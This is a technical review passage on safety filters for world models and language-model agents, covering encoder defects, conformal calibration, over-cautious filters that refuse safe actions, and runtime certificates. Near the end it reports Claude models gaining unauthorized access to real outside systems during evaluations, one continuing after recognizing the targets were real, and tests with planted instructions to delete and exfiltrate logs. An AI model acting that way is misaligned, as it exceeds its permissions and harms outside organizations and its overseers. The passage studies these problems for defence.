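Kim and colleagues had already shown such gaps on real robots, in the wax and rice tasks. Mootz and colleagues add an estimate of how much of a guarantee still holds despite these gaps. They trained small neural networks to compress the four numbers that describe a simulated cart-pole into two. The cart has to stay within 2 m of the centre of its track, and the margin is $1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position in metres.

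All the encoders learned to make $z$ predictable and to let a controller imitate an expert. The safety-trained half also had to keep enough information in $z$ for a linear formula to recover $p$. Both groups used the same 40 recorded runs and 30 random seeds, and they imitated the expert equally well, with error as low as the noise in the expert's actions allowed.

One plain encoder let the cart leave the track, and the comparison leaves it out.

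| | Plain encoders | Safety-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a non-empty certified region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The certified region consists of the internal states where the barrier is high enough to cover both margins. A defect of 0.803 means that two states with the same $z$ can differ by about 1.6 m in the cart's distance from the edge, on a track that extends only 2 m each way. For the safety-trained encoders, this difference is about 6 cm.

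The barrier can't exceed 1. For the plain encoders, the margin for model error averaged 0.195, and this and the median defect together use up almost the whole range. The designer also has to lower the barrier to calibrate it, which uses up the rest. For the safety-trained encoders, the margin was larger, at 0.345, but the defect added little to it.

The latent-model error would have been a poor guide. It was somewhat higher for the safety-trained encoders, but the difference could be chance ($p = 0.08$), and the two groups' ranges overlapped widely. Their ranges for the fiber defect didn't overlap.

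The figure of 29 out of 30 depends on the rate $\alpha$ at which the barrier may shrink, which Mootz and colleagues set to 4. At rates of 1, 2 and 8, the certified region was non-empty for 3, 19 and 30 of the safety-trained encoders, because the margin for model error, $L\gamma/\alpha$, gets smaller as $\alpha$ grows. The region was empty for every plain encoder at every rate, since $\alpha$ has no effect on the defect.

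An empty region doesn't mean the controller is dangerous. All 29 plain encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track in every test run, but the bound couldn't confirm it. The excluded encoder had the opposite error. In one of its five runs, the cart reached the edge of the track, where the true margin is zero, while the barrier's value was still 0.26.

Mootz and colleagues stress that even a non-empty region is an estimate, not a certificate. They calculated the model error, the defect and the calibration from sampled runs, so a state that no run visited could be worse. They estimated the defect by comparing visited states whose internal states were close but not identical, and by searching along the fibers for low margins. Both estimates can be too high or too low. Mootz and colleagues did not build a filter that enforces the tightened barrier.

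Their encoders also received the true physical state, and the training used an expert that could see all of it. World models that learn from camera images have neither. The theory requires a smooth encoder without memory, and extending it to encoders that update a running memory is an open problem. A language-model agent, which builds its internal state from a window of text, is even further from these assumptions. The argument about monitors still applies, because it doesn't require smoothness. If two situations give the agent the same text and lead to the same actions, a monitor that sees only the text and the actions cannot tell them apart.

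Finally, the defect is informative only if the margin is graded. Designers often have only outcomes logged as "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to a margin of 1 or 0. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that the defect is then 1 if any fiber contains both outcomes. An encoder that confuses one safe state with one unsafe state scores the same as one that confuses thousands of such pairs, so the paper ranks encoders by how many safe actions they force a cautious filter to refuse.

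## What does it cost to require safety in every consistent state?

An agent that has to be safe in every consistent state must give up any action that leads to failure in even one of them. Suppose the shopping agent knows that the user's balance is between $2,050 and $2,700, and the balance must not fall below $2,000. The agent can spend only $50, although the user may be able to afford $700. If the balance could be as low as $2,000, the agent can't buy anything.

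### When no way forward is safe

In a crowd, this requirement can cause what Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, call the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A simple planner assumes that each person keeps their present velocity, apart from random changes. Until a new observation arrives, its uncertainty about each person's position grows with every second it looks ahead. The set of positions each person could reach also grows. If nobody walks faster than 2 m/s, a person can be anywhere in a circle of 12.6 m² one second from now. With 0.55 people per square metre, about seven people could reach any given spot on the floor within that second. In such a crowd, a robot that must be safe in every consistent state has no safe place to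 move, and even standing still is unsafe unless its designers decide not to count a person walking into a stationary robot as a failure.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that more accurate predictions of each person's path don't solve the problem. When people walk shoulder to shoulder, a robot that knows each path exactly still finds no gap and goes around them, although they would have stepped aside. In one run in a university dining hall, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. Trautman instead built a planner that expects people and robots to make room for each other. Over 488 runs, its most developed version did about as well as human operators at close to 1 person per square metre. A planner without this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its extra caution didn't make it safer.

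Modeling the possibility that people step aside doesn't help a robot that must be safe in every case, because they might not. The robot needs either an assumption that rules out people who refuse to give way or, as in Trautman's planner, a probability that people will give way.

A robot can also be over-cautious long before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. It cites one experiment in which performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not freeze until the density reached 0.55.

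### Counting the safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter treats all the states consistent with the agent's internal state alike, so it refuses some safe actions along with the unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* estimates how many safe actions the filter refuses, using only logged actions labeled as hazards or safe. An action is a hazard if the agent's fallback policy can no longer prevent a failure afterwards, and safe otherwise.

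An encoder that processes images gives almost every logged moment its own internal state, so two moments rarely match exactly. The paper therefore groups similar internal states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

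Here is a small count with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if the filter may accept no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 25 | 1 | Refuse |
| C | 20 | 9 | Refuse |
| D | 15 | 0 | Accept |
| E | 0 | 10 | Refuse |

Cells B and C contain both kinds of action, so the overlap is (25 + 20) / 100 = 45%.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged hazard. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a logged hazard, including the safe actions in it, and those safe actions make up the overlap. It can accept all the other cells.

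The measured overlap depends on the size of the cells. If they are so small that each contains one logged action, the overlap is zero for every encoder, so designers can compare encoders only at the same cell size. A classifier that reads the internal state itself can also separate safe actions from hazards within a cell, unless their internal states are exactly the same.

In the count above, refusing cell B to block its single hazard also means refusing 25 safe actions. A filter allowed to miss one hazard in 20 can accept cell B, which means it refuses only 20% of the safe actions.

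### Limiting the probability of failure

A chance constraint allows failure in some consistent states as long as they are improbable enough. It requires

$$P(s_t \in F \mid \text{what the agent has observed}) \le \delta$$

for a limit $\delta$ that the designers choose, such as 1%. Suppose the agent at the fork believes with a probability of 99.5% that the left branch is closed. All-states safety forbids the right branch, because it might be the closed one. A chance constraint of 1% permits it. If the probability is only 51%, the constraint forbids both branches, and the car has to brake.

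A designer can also keep a set of states whose total probability is at least $1-\delta$ and require an action to be safe in all of them. An action that passes can fail only if the true state is outside the set, so its probability of failure is at most $\delta$. This is stricter than the chance constraint, because an action may also be safe in many of the omitted states.

Both methods need a decoder that returns probabilities. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026), in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, define one for a controller with a learned internal state. The agent has a distribution $q$ over internal states, given its history, and the decoder gives a distribution over world states for each of them. Combining the two gives

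$$p(s_t \mid \text{history}) = \int p(s_t \mid z)\; q(z \mid \text{history})\, dz .$$

Their controller keeps a margin from its limits that grows with its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the latest observation. An observation given a probability of 50% produces a surprise of 0.69, and one given 1% produces 4.6. If the designer sets the margin to a tenth of the surprise, the margin is 0.07 for the first observation and 0.46 for the second. In a simulation where the system's dynamics changed abruptly, the controller stayed within its limits and recovered its accuracy. A controller with a fixed margin also stayed within the limits but remained more conservative.

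The proof shows that the predicted internal state satisfies the constraints with high probability, then concludes the same about the world state without accounting for the decoder's error. A chance constraint is also only as reliable as the agent's probabilities, because an agent that is confident but wrong can easily satisfy it.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration limits the rate of missed hazards without requiring correct probabilities. Suppose a filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold $\tau$. To set $\tau$, the designer runs the filter on $n$ recorded hazards that were not used in training, chooses a permitted miss rate $\delta$, and rounds $\delta(n+1)$ down to a whole number $k$. The threshold $\tau$ is then the $k$-th smallest of the hazards' scores.

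Suppose nine recorded hazards have the scores 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.78, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.97, and the designer permits a miss rate of 20%. Then $k$ is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the threshold is 0.44. The filter misses a tenth hazard only if the hazard scores below 0.44, making its score the lowest or second-lowest of the ten. If the tenth hazard is equally likely to have any rank, the probability of a miss is 2 in 10.

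That step assumes the ten hazards are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change the probability of any outcome. The new hazard is then statistically no different from the recorded ones. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Several hazards from the same drive usually aren't independent, because they share a road and weather, so a designer might take only one from each drive.

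The bound holds even if the scores are poor. A poor classifier gives some hazards low scores, which lowers the threshold, and the filter then blocks more safe actions. The number of recorded hazards also limits how low a miss rate the designer can guarantee. A miss rate of 2% requires at least 49 recorded hazards, and 1% requires at least 99. No finite number can guarantee a miss rate of zero unless the filter blocks every action.

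### Three encoders in a maze

In the maze experiment, where a ball has to avoid the walls and a block, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* also builds a filter on each of the three encoders. The first is the world model's own encoder, which the planner also uses. The second is a version of that encoder with safety labels added to its training, and the third is a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

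The experimenters divided the internal states into 100 groups and the actions into nine groups to measure the overlap. They used 598 recorded hazards, one per episode, to set each filter's threshold for $\delta = 2\%$. Rounding 0.02 × 599 = 11.98 down gives 11, so the threshold was the 11th-lowest score. The planner was the same in every case, and the ball braked when a filter refused an action.

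| | Planner's encoder | Labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Ball stopped short of the goal without a collision | 61% | 68% | 22% |

All three filters missed about 2% of the hazards, as designed, but they interfered with the planner to different degrees. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of the episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these collision figures to 6% and 1%, and the planner still reached 72% of the goals. The other two filters also prevented most collisions, but mainly by stopping the ball.

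With 200 groups instead of 100, the overlap figures fall to 84–86% for the planner's encoder and 37% for the separate one, but the first still has more overlap. Allowing a few missed hazards and letting a classifier read the internal state directly also reduces the share of safe actions refused. On the separate encoder, a filter that decided cell by cell refused 42–44% of safe actions in new data and missed about 1% of the hazards.

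The filters blocked many more safe actions as the permitted miss rate fell. At a permitted rate of 20%, every filter blocked about 4% of safe actions. At 0.2%, the filter on the planner's encoder blocked 67% and the one on the separate encoder blocked 28%. These results come from one maze, and the planner's encoder and the version with added labels were each trained only once.

### What the 2% averages over

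A conformal bound applies to an average taken partly over possible calibration sets. In the example with nine hazards, an unlucky designer may record only obvious ones, whose high scores make the threshold too high. About one in five calibration sets of that size gives a filter that misses more than 30% of new hazards. Others give filters that miss fewer than 20%, and the average over all sets is 20%. A larger set reduces this variation, but even with 598 hazards, about a third of the possible sets give a miss rate above 2%. The designer normally has one calibration set and can't tell from the bound whether it is one of these.

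The bound also applies only to the average over all kinds of hazard. The filter on the planner's encoder missed 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused. It did better with walls because the ball's position and velocity help predict a collision with a wall but contain no information about the block. The filter on the separate encoder missed 2.9% of the block hazards.

The miss rate is the probability that the filter accepts an action, given that the action is a hazard. How often the ball gets into danger therefore also depends on how often the planner proposes hazards. The calibration data in the maze came from random actions, but a planner heading for a goal may propose different kinds of hazard. The paper leaves extending its bound to the planner's own proposals for future work.

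### Small risks over many steps

If an agent runs a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps, and the risks are independent, the chance that it never fails is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37 .$$

To keep the chance of any failure over the 100 steps at 1%, the agent can take a risk of only about 0.01% at each step. As in the lottery paradox, every action can meet a risk limit while the combined risk of all the actions exceeds it.

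The risk over a whole trip depends on whether failures at different steps are independent. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of starting with a faulty brake, and nothing else can make it fail. The chance of failure over the whole trip is then also 1%, however many steps it has. But if failures at different steps exclude one another, 100 risks of 1% add up to certain failure. A designer who knows just the 1% risk at each of 100 steps can therefore conclude only that the chance of no failure is between 0% and 99%.

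Replanning can hide how collision risk accumulates. Suppose every plan a robot makes has a 1% risk of collision, spread evenly over the next 10 s, and the robot replaces its plan every second with a new one of the same kind. Its current plan always meets a 1% limit, but the robot runs a 0.1% risk each second, which adds up to about 9.5% after 100 s. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) warns of this effect and notes that the robot's lifetime risk depends on its past actions. If the total limit is 1% and the robot has already run a 0.6% risk, it should choose a plan with a risk of at most 0.4%.

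The paper also defines a stricter requirement that the robot has to meet at every moment, given what it has observed so far. As with Alice and Bob, a limit on the average isn't enough. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between a path with a 1.5% risk and one with a 0.5% risk meets a 1% limit before the toss, but half the time it then takes the path that exceeds the limit.

### Sets that grow when predictions fail

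A threshold from old data may be wrong once the world changes. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, adjust the filter while the robot is running. The filter uses the world model's recent prediction errors to choose a radius $q$ and rates a proposed action by the worst value within that radius of the predicted internal state $\hat{z}_{t+1}$:

$$\bar{V} = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

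If $\bar{V}$ is too low, the fallback policy takes over. When the model predicts well, the radius is small, and the filter interferes little.

To set the radius, Cao and Bansal use adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal calibration that doesn't assume exchangeability. The radius is large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the past errors. After each step, the filter updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

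where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 if it didn't. They choose a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda$ of 0.05. An error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the radius, and an error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. The two changes balance when one error in five falls outside. Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because internal states far from the prediction may not correspond to any real situation.

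In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error jumped, the radius grew, and the adaptive filter steered the car past an obstacle that the car hit with each of three other filters. In 480 further runs, a real robot arm tried to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the filters received outdated observations, the best of the other three rescued 50% fewer failing runs than the adaptive filter.

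The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With the settings for the real arm, the error is guaranteed, with 75% probability, to exceed the radius in at most about 45% of the steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The guarantee also covers only the size of the error, not what the robot does. Cao and Bansal say that their method reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. The bound also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene.

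### Treating unfamiliar situations as failures

A world model can also be wrong about situations that its training data didn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data in which no car entered a certain forbidden region. When the model simulated the car driving in, it predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. Seo and colleagues therefore add unfamiliar situations to the failure set, so that the fallback policy learns to avoid them too.

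To detect unfamiliar situations, the filter uses several networks trained to predict the next internal state and measures how much their predictions disagree. Conformal calibration sets the limit on disagreement. The calibration data contain only familiar situations, since nobody has examples of everything unfamiliar, so calibration guarantees only that the filter will rarely flag a familiar run. It doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar situations the filter will detect.

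A stricter limit can make a filter recognise fewer safe states. In a simulation with a car, the filter with the calibrated limit recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. A looser limit reduced the first figure to 43%. A stricter limit raised it only to 96% and reduced the second figure to 85%.

Seo and colleagues also had a simulated arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three from 1,000 starting positions.

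| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, but with a measure that mixes in ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Random variation in the outcome doesn't mean that training data are missing. The filter that didn't distinguish the two had slightly fewer failures than the best filter but left far more tasks unfinished.

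Agreement between networks doesn't show that they are right. When Cao and Bansal ran this filter on the slippery road, the networks agreed but were all wrong, so the filter raised no alarm before the collision. In a harder simulation, where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, the filter had the fewest failures when the experimenters disturbed the world model, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

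### What calibration can't repair

If the internal state doesn't distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one, both get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. In the 600 pairs of maze scenes that differ only in the block's position, the calibrated filter on the planner's encoder rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair. The filter on the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of the pairs.

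The same thing can happen at the fork. Suppose a designer has recorded 1,000 hazards, and 10 of them are collisions at forks where the agent didn't know which branch was closed. Those 10 score 0.5, and the other 990 score above 0.6. At a permitted miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score, which is above 0.6, so the filter accepts all 10 fork hazards and still meets its bound. If the designer calibrates on fork hazards alone, the threshold is 0.5, and the filter refuses both branches on every approach, so the car always brakes even though one branch is always open.

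The adaptive method has the same limitation, because it measures errors in the internal state. Its radius would have been the same in the two cart-pole runs of Mootz and colleagues, although the carts ran off opposite ends of the track.

Calibration also can't restore a true state that the set omits. Suppose a set of possible road conditions contains the true one 99% of the time, and the agent drives only at speeds safe for every condition in the set. The chance of failure is then at most 1%. But this limit is an average over all drives. If the omitted condition is always black ice, nearly all the failures may happen on the few freezing mornings, when the risk can be far higher than 1%. And if the designers calibrated in summer, the recorded roads aren't exchangeable with winter ones, so even the average guarantee no longer holds.

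## How do language-model agents handle several possible worlds?

A language-model agent that deletes files or spends money acts on text, including the user's instructions, notes retrieved from a memory store, and tool outputs such as directory listings or error messages. The language model encodes this text into its internal state $z$. Any piece of the text can be out of date, contradict another piece, or be false because an attacker planted it.

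### One conclusion per fact

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most memory systems for agents store a single conclusion for each fact. Suppose an online service repeatedly times out. The agent stores "the service failed", although a temporary limit on requests could also have caused the timeouts. It then avoids the service, so it never makes the observation that could correct the record.

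Liao and colleagues store every candidate explanation with a probability. When new evidence of strength $\Delta$ supports a candidate with probability $p$, its probability becomes $1-(1-p)(1-\Delta)$, capped at 0.99. For example, evidence of strength 0.5 raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.8. The probabilities of rival candidates don't have to add up to 1, so a designer can't use them directly in a chance constraint.

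Other designs keep several possibilities. *LAMB* (2026) combines a shared record of what has happened with several competing hypotheses, and scores each hypothesis by how well it predicted the latest outcome. In *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a separate program keeps a belief state and the language model only chooses actions. Keeping the belief state again requires a model of the environment.

An agent can also have the right information and not use it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark invalidates an earlier one without mentioning it. In one, a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% of the questions right, and its answers depended heavily on the wording. It was right 92% of the time when the two remarks concerned the same fact and the question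 was whether the old one still held, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. A decoder that questions the agent can therefore return different states from the same history.

In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved text contained the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. So an agent may act on the wrong state even when its evidence identifies the right one.

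### A guardrail that learns from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail, ReGuard, in three simulated settings. ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They used reinforcement learning to train it to estimate the safety value of each answer it could give, based on the safety margin that the simulator returned after each action. A negative value marks an action as unsafe, and the answer with the highest value is the fallback.

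In the driving test, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles, and every half second the agent chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight.

| Guardrail in the driving test | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, but with the true state as input | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, with text as input | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's verdict on each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
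| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

GPT-5 was the best of five general models that received only a prompt. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognize actions that cause an immediate failure. When the monitor stopped the agent after detecting danger, the agent reached the goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. Adding a separate recovery policy helped little, because the monitor reacted too late for the agent to recover.

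ReGuard's monitor classified as unsafe only 56% of the proposed actions after which its fallback couldn't prevent a failure. Hidden information can explain few of these errors, because the text described the car and the track almost completely.

In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from 7 of 8 starting carts, while three small Llama models each succeeded from 4 or 5. In the driver-assistance test, ReGuard wrote advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model, whenever the driver's intended action looked dangerous. This raised the share of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who follows only advice that sounds urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

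| Setting | What determines failure | What the text stated |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Position, heading, obstacles, track edges | All of these, with distances to the centimetre |
| Shopping | Cart total | Every price and the total |
| Driver assistance | As in driving, plus how the driver reacts to advice | All of these, including the driver's attitude to advice, and the correct steering action |

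The text therefore included almost everything the safety margin depended on, so a single estimate was nearly equivalent to the set of states consistent with the text. The results show that a small language model can learn from text which situations are recoverable. They don't show how ReGuard behaves when a safe and an unsafe state produce the same text. An experimenter could test this by leaving an obstacle out of the description, delaying the text by a step or hiding the driver's attitude.

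Even the shopping test has a small gap of this kind. The instructions limit the total cost of the order to $50, but the margin uses the cart total, and the sample page shows no amount for shipping and tax. A $48 cart therefore passes even if delivery brings the order above $50.

Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for the learned guardrail. They suggest that conformal methods could be used to obtain one afterwards, provided, as usual, that the calibration cases resemble later ones.

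### Acting only if every possible world allows it

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *SafeCommit*, start from the problem that ReGuard's tests leave out. They place a program between the agent and its tools. The program keeps a list of possible worlds, each of which is one reading of the evidence, such as "this record is current" or "an attacker planted this record". If $S_{\text{kept}}$ is the set of worlds on the list, an action $a$ receives a certificate only if

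$$U(a) = \{\, s \in S_{\text{kept}} : a \text{ is unsafe in } s \,\} = \varnothing .$$

This is all-states safety for one action, with a list of worlds in place of the consistent set.

In their example, a user asks the agent to delete some temporary files and send a note when it's done. According to the agent's memory, a certain folder is disposable and a certain address is the approved recipient. The directory listing shows recent files but not whether the folder now links to shared results. Nothing recent confirms the address either. The agent has permission to delete files in this workspace, so an ordinary access check would allow the deletion.

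| Possible world | Delete the folder | Send the note |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right about both | Safe | Safe |
| The folder now holds shared results | Unsafe | Safe |
| The folder is disposable, but the address is planted or out of date | Safe | Unsafe |

Each action is unsafe in one world, so the program certifies neither. It looks for a low-risk check, which Akewar and Ranjan call a probe, and chooses the one that should remove the most blocking worlds for the resources it uses. If the three worlds have equal weight, the one that blocks deletion has weight 1/3. Looking up the folder's owner and link status rules out this world with probability 2/3, so the expected reduction in blocking weight is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Asking the user "are you sure?" may not reduce it at all, because the user may not know that the folder has changed.

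If the folder turns out to be private, the program certifies the deletion. If it turns out shared, the agent can move the files to a place where a person can restore them. If no check is worth running, the program waits for more evidence, passes the decision to a person or does nothing.

The list only needs to record which actions each possible world permits. Worlds that permit the same actions count as one, so with three possible actions the list needs at most $2^3 = 8$ entries.

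### Where the bound α + β comes from

The program first generates candidate worlds from the memories, tool outputs and rules, possibly with a language model's help, and deletes those that contradict hard evidence. It then scores each remaining world, giving higher scores to those that rely on old records or disagree with recent tool outputs, and keeps those that score at or below a threshold.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold here from the scores of true worlds, whereas in the maze experiment it used the scores of recorded hazards. The designer collects past cases in which the true world is known and records that world's score in each. With 2,000 cases and a permitted error $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is the 1,901st smallest score. If a new case is statistically like the old ones, its true world passes with at least 95% probability.

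A certified action is safe in every world on the list, so it can be unsafe in reality only if the true world is missing. This can happen in two ways. With probability $\beta$, nobody proposed the true world. Otherwise, with probability at most $\alpha$, the threshold removed it. Therefore

$$P(\text{unsafe commit}) \;\le\; \beta + (1-\beta)\,\alpha \;\le\; \alpha + \beta .$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the middle expression is 14.5% and the simpler bound is 15%.

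The designer chooses $\alpha$ but not $\beta$, and calibration can't reduce $\beta$. Suppose, in the folder example, that the folder has become shared and the address is also planted. The proposal then misses the true world, because none of the three listed worlds has both faults. The program checks the folder, correctly finds that it is shared, and removes the two worlds in which it is disposable, including the only one in which the address is planted. The address is valid in the remaining world, so the program certifies the note and the agent sends it to the attacker.

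The bound also depends on the designers having correctly specified which actions are safe in each world, and it applies to a single decision. Akewar and Ranjan suggest that an agent making many commitments could divide one risk budget among them.

### A simulator with the answer on the list

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator that contains no language model. Each episode has three to six possible worlds and three actions. The evidence is stale, conflicting, planted by an attacker or based on permissions that have changed. They set $\alpha$ to 5%, allowed at most two checks, and averaged the results over ten runs of 4,000 episodes.

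| Method | Unsafe commits | Tasks completed | Fallbacks | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-scoring world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Fall back if the scores are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Check one random world, then act on the best that remains | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

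Without checks, SafeCommit was safe largely because it refused to act in more than half of the episodes. A single check raised the share of completed tasks from 44.7% to 95.1% and left the rate of unsafe commits almost unchanged.

The 41.2% depends on how often the simulator gives a misleading world the best score, so it doesn't estimate how often real agents go wrong. With planted records, the figure was 62.5%. One random check removed most of the risk, so the certificate's own contribution is the further drop from 4.8% to 2.6%. The certificate helped most when records conflicted. In those cases, a random check often examined a world irrelevant to the disagreement and left 8.2% of commits unsafe, compared with 1.2% for SafeCommit.

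These results come from favorable conditions. The checks always return the truth, the safety labels are exact, and in the main test the true world is always among the proposed ones, so $\beta$ is zero. In a separate test, Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of 10.1% of episodes. Unsafe commits rose to 10.1%, within the bound of 15.1%. The fallback rate stayed at zero because the remaining worlds agreed on an action and the program certified it.

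A designer can reduce refusals by weakening the rule. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a layer that also postpones an action until the required evidence is in, but after three postponements it allows the action and records what was missing. This keeps the coding agent working, but the action may be unsafe in a world that the evidence has not ruled out.

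ReGuard looks many steps ahead but treats the text as if it were consistent with only one world, while SafeCommit compares several possible worlds but judges one action at a time. SafeCommit therefore accounts for a failure that becomes unavoidable later only if the designers have already marked the action leading to that failure as unsafe.

### A test or the live internet

Real agents also reject a true world that they have considered. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in a few of 141,006 test runs, its Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A realistic target was consistent with both a simulation and the real internet, because such tests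 often include realistic details. One model's written reasoning noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real. The model then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never revisited the question. In the terms of Akewar and Ranjan's bound, the true world was on the list and the model removed it on weak evidence. A requirement to be safe in both worlds would have ruled out the plan, but such a requirement must be enforced to work. Another model recognized that its targets were real and continued anyway, while a third stopped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) leaves unsettled what the models believed. It advises testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment. Such an instruction applies whether or not the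 environment is a simulation.

### Certificates over yes-or-no facts

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) reduce the agent's whole transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, instead of listing possible worlds. In their file-system test, the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has already issued a destructive command. These four predicates give 16 combinations, each of which is one abstract state. The reduction works like an encoder with very large fibers, since a great many transcripts and situations share each abstract state.

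A shield lists the tool calls the agent may make in each abstract state. Halting and handing over to a person is always on the list. For every other call, the designers specify which abstract states could follow, and logs of past runs show how often each one did. Because the logs are finite, Baheri and Wei put a margin of error around each set of frequencies. They then calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm within $T$ calls, over all frequencies inside the margins and all agents that obey the shield. The result doesn't depend on the language model, so the designers can replace the model without recalculating.

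If the logs contain too few examples of a call, the calculation allows any of its listed outcomes to have any probability, so the shield can block a hazard that never occurred in the logs. In the file-system test, a rival shield that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent under it always caused harm. The same kind of agent never caused harm under Baheri and Wei's shield, which forbade only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call.

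Seven agents, six of them based on small open language models, also ran for 150 episodes each. In 39 of each agent's episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The agents' rates of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% without the shield, and none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe with it. One model completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, up from 3.3% without it, because after a blocked call it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

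The certificate rests on the assumption that the next abstract state depends only on the current one and the call, so every situation in a fiber must have the same chances of leading to harm. Suppose no predicate records whether a folder is shared. A private folder and a shared one then have the same abstract state, although only deleting the shared one is harmful. If the logs contain thousands of private-folder deletions, the calculated risk will be close to zero for shared folders too.

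Baheri and Wei calculate that a violation raises the certified risk by up to $T\eta/2$ over $T$ calls, where $\eta$ is the most that the rest of the transcript can change the probabilities of the next state, adding up the changes over all outcomes. With ten calls and an $\eta$ of 0.1, the increase is up to 50 percentage points. Their risk budget in the file-system test was 5%, so even a shield with no other risk could tolerate an $\eta$ of at most 0.01 over ten calls.

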